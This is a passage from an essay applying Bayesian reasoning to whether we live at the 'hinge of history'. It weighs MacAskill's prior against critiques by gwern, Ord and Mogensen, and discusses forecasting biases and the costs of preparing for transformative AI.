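His arithmetic is right. The more often people miss great changes, the weaker the evidence a feeling of great change provides. The Bayes factor of that feeling is the share of exceptional eras that feel exceptional, divided by the share of ordinary eras that do. MacAskill had set the first share at 100 percent. If people are as blind as gwern suggests and only 30 percent of exceptional eras feel exceptional, the Bayes factor falls from 100 to 30, and the chance that an apparent hinge is the real one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,300.

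Gwern's point matters more for people who feel that nothing special is happening. Under MacAskill's assumption, that feeling would prove that they did not live at the hinge. If people miss 70 percent of exceptional eras, the feeling has a Bayes factor of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. That only slightly lowers the chance that they live at the hinge, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 140,000.

The same calculation for transformative AI gives very different answers because the prior is much higher. The table uses an illustrative prior of 1 in 100, half of Karnofsky's crude figure for any one century.

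| Exceptional eras that feel exceptional | Ordinary eras that feel exceptional | Chance of the hinge if the era feels exceptional | Chance of transformative AI if the era feels exceptional | Chance of transformative AI if the era feels ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 23% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 10% | 1 in 33,000 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1% |

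In the last row, both kinds of era feel exceptional equally often, so the feeling is no evidence either way and the probability stays at the prior. Misses do not offset false alarms in this calculation, because a miss lowers the numerator and a false alarm raises the denominator, and both changes make the fraction smaller.

These figures apply only to a general feeling about the times. An AI system's test score has its own Bayes factor, and the fact that people in other centuries expected the Last Judgement doesn't lower it.

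### How low should the prior be?

Since the priors account for the gap between the table's hinge and AI columns, MacAskill's critics have focused on his prior. Toby Ord argued in the comments that this prior should fall as time passes, because no later century can be the decisive one if humanity goes extinct or fixes its values for good in an early century. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one.

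*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years, because a more populous century holds more human activity. About one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent in another standard version of the rule.

With a prior of 5 percent and the reduced Bayes factor of 30, the chance becomes about 61 percent. The assumption that people usually miss exceptional eras cut the answer to about a third of its earlier value, while replacing MacAskill's prior with Ord's multiplied it by about 2,000. But Ord's figure is the chance that a decisive event such as extinction happens this century, whereas MacAskill's is the chance that we are better placed to do good than anyone else ever will be.

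MacAskill objected that, under Laplace's rule, the first human being would have had a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the future population is unknown or where an early event rules out later ones. He also admitted that his rule implies only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting this far without a decisive event, which he said "reflects poorly on the prior".

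But Ord's objection to MacAskill's prior is harder to answer. Under that prior, our century is almost certainly not the most influential. A century in which humanity died out probably would be the most influential, so the prior implies that humanity almost certainly won't die out this century. MacAskill would have reached that reassuring conclusion before looking at any evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

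Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, traces the problem to MacAskill's definition. In a later version of the argument, MacAskill took the hypothesis to mean that we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars, whereas Parfit had meant that these are dangerous centuries that humanity might not survive. Under MacAskill's definition, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge would also know that humanity would survive, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction.

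Mogensen proposes to assume only that the expected number of future people is enormous, which still allows for early extinction. The prior is then the average of the chances in each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is. This can be far higher than the chance calculated from the expected population. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that 10 million people will ever live and a 50 percent chance that 10 trillion will. The expected population is about 5 trillion, which would give a random person a 1 in 5 million chance of being among the million most influential. But if only 10 million people ever live, that chance is 1 in 10, so the prior is about 5 percent.

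Mogensen applies this to the real case. MacAskill had calculated that if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them is among the top million, so the prior is at least 1 in 77,000, about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure.

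The mathematics is correct, but all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. If a trillion trillion people will live after us, the chance that we outrank nearly all of them is as small as MacAskill said. Mogensen's correction therefore supports Parfit's claim that we live at a dangerous and decisive time. It gives little support to the claim that whoever controls the first superintelligence will set the course of a galaxy-wide civilisation, which depends on humanity having a long future.

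MacAskill's side could try to defend the low prior by counting the people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that a donor deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare the present only with the future. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, so he can't object that such a position in history would be a remarkable coincidence.

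MacAskill himself moved some way from his tiny prior. He reasoned that if the most influential time has a 10 percent chance of falling in a period of unusually fast growth, it has at least a 10 percent chance of falling in the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is at least 1 in 1,000 for each. In 2019 his overall estimate for our own century was between 0.1 and 1 percent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

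None of this affects the prior for transformative AI, which doesn't require our century to outrank all others.

### Three ways the errors could combine

Suppose we score how unusual eras are from 0 to 10, with an ordinary era at 4 and an exceptional one at 9. Whether chronocentrism and normalcy bias cancel out depends on how each changes people's estimates of these scores.

The two biases might be fixed shifts. Suppose chronocentrism adds two points to people's impression of how special any era is, and normalcy bias subtracts two. People then correctly see the ordinary era as a 4 and the exceptional one as a 9. If normalcy bias subtracts only one point, every era seems one point too special, and anyone who knew this could correct for it. But the errors offset in every era only if each bias has the same strength in all circumstances.

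The two tendencies might instead be random errors, so that people's impressions scatter around the true score. If the typical error is two points (a standard deviation of 2) and people call an era exceptional when it seems to score above 6.5, they will recognise 89 percent of exceptional eras and be wrong about 11 percent of ordinary ones. Their impression then has a Bayes factor of about 8.5. If there is a second, independent source of error of the same size, the errors still average zero, but people recognise only 81 percent of exceptional eras and misjudge 19 percent of ordinary ones. The Bayes factor falls to about 4.3, so the impression is about half as strong as evidence.

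The remaining possibility is that people compress differences, so that every era seems closer to the middle of the scale than it is, except one that scores exactly 5. If they halve each era's distance from 5, an ordinary era that scores 4 seems to score 4.5, and an exceptional one that scores 9 seems to score 7. If there are four ordinary eras for every exceptional one, people overrate each ordinary era by half a point and underrate the exceptional one by two points, so the errors add up to zero. A researcher who averaged the errors would report that people have no bias, even though they had misjudged all five eras.

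| How the errors work | Ordinary era (true score 4) | Exceptional era (true score 9) | How to correct an impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and opposite fixed shifts | 4 | 9 | Leave it alone |
| Random errors | 4 on average, with wide scatter | 9 on average, with wide scatter | Move it towards the prior |
| Compression by half | 4.5 | 7 | Move it further from the middle |

A woman convinced that she lives in extraordinary times should weaken her belief if people's errors are random, but strengthen it if people compress their judgments toward the middle. She can't tell which correction applies by noting that people make mistakes in both directions, because that is true in both cases.

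Fixed shifts fit the evidence worst. The 2022 forecasters underrated a fast change and overrated slow ones. Compression would produce that pattern, but random error could too, because the questions covered few subjects. System neglect is a form of compression, since people treat very different settings as more alike than they are. The diplomats' cables look more like random error, because the same labels produced many misses and many false alarms.

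People probably do both, which makes compression hard to undo. If compression halves an impression's distance from the middle of the scale, reversing it means doubling that distance, which also doubles any random error. On a scale with a midpoint of 5, an impression of 7 that might be off by one point either way would become a 9 that might be off by two.

People also risk counting the same doubt twice if they shade their judgement towards a moderate value, as Augenblick and colleagues think they do, and then lower it again because people overrate their own times.

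### Overraters and underraters may be different people

In the models so far, the same person makes both errors. Two essays from the autumn of 2026 describe errors that may belong to different people. Seavey (2026), in *End-of-History Illusion and the Age of Crisis*, discusses cases from medieval doomsday to today's crises and argues that every generation thinks it stands at history's turning point. A month earlier, in *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) complained about people who turn to history to make sense of the present. He notes that they compare it to the rise of fascism, the nuclear arms race or the Cold War, whose endings we know. Fascism lost, and the great powers managed the arms race. He thinks such comparisons usually comfort people and so mislead them.

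Seavey describes the mood of whole generations and Tooze describes the habits of commentators, so both could be right. Tooze's criticism doesn't fit everyone who uses these comparisons, since many people who mention fascism are trying to warn people.

If the errors do belong to different people, averaging can cancel them. Suppose five people put the chance of some upheaval at 40 percent, five others put it at 1 percent, and the best estimate from the evidence is 20 percent. The group's average, 20.5 percent, is almost exactly right even though every member is badly wrong. This is probably part of why taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament. But the method works only if the group includes both camps in suitable numbers. A government that asked only the heads of AI companies, or only superforecasters, would get one camp's error in full.

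It also means the same advice can't suit everybody. Superforecasters who lowered their expectations of AI further, on the grounds that people exaggerate how unusual their own times are, would have done even worse on the mathematics questions, but the same adjustment would have improved Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by 2025.

MacAskill himself changed his view. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the world. The first is to assume that our time is probably typical and that broad trends will continue, which he said is how superforecasters tend to reason. The second is to work from a detailed understanding of how a particular process operates. He thought the second approach had done better on the coronavirus, vaccine timing, solar power and AI, and that some people who bet on it had earned far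 more than the market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with a co-author, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

He wished he had done this comparison formally, and he said that superforecasters did not share many of his new views. His successes all come from cases where something did grow fast or arrive early. A fair score would also include detailed arguments for upheavals that never came, such as those behind some market forecasts for nanotechnology. His cases show that assuming a typical era leads to misses, as gwern had said, but they leave out the false alarms that had worried MacAskill in 2019.

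### A miss and a false alarm have different costs

Even if the two errors were equally common, they would not be equally harmful. Suppose that preparing for an upheaval that never comes wastes one unit of money, and that being unprepared for a real one does 100 units of avoidable damage. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the upheaval is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. For someone who feels that the present is exceptional, the earlier table puts the chance of transformative AI at 50 percent in the top row and 23 percent in the row below. Both are well above 1 percent, so they should prepare whether or not they correct for missed eras.

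For a person to whom the same era feels ordinary, the chance is about 0.7 percent, just below the threshold for preparing. If the damage is 200 units instead of 100, the threshold drops to 0.5 percent, and that person should prepare too. MacAskill similarly found it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into the work that would matter most at the hinge of history, whether they gave the hypothesis a 30 percent chance or 0.1 percent.

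False alarms are expensive in his view too, because a donor who spends money now can't invest it. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return were one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, its share of that economy would grow about sevenfold over the same period. Donors who wrongly believed that they lived at the hinge would deprive a more influential generation of that money.

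One reader of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* concluded that, with such a low prior and such weak evidence, even people who do live at the most influential time should not believe it. If every generation reasoned as MacAskill recommends, nearly all would be right, but the generation that was wrong would be the one whose mistake mattered most.

The reader suggested comparing the evidence with what one can expect to see later. If the prior that a given decade is the hinge is one in a million and the evidence raises it to 1 percent, that decade is still probably not the hinge. But if no stronger sign is likely for another thousand years, it may be right to drop everything else and act. MacAskill replied that he found it hard to imagine being so sure that the chance would be far lower in each of the next 99 decades. He preferred to divide the effort, with some people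 acting now in case this is the hinge and others saving for a later one.
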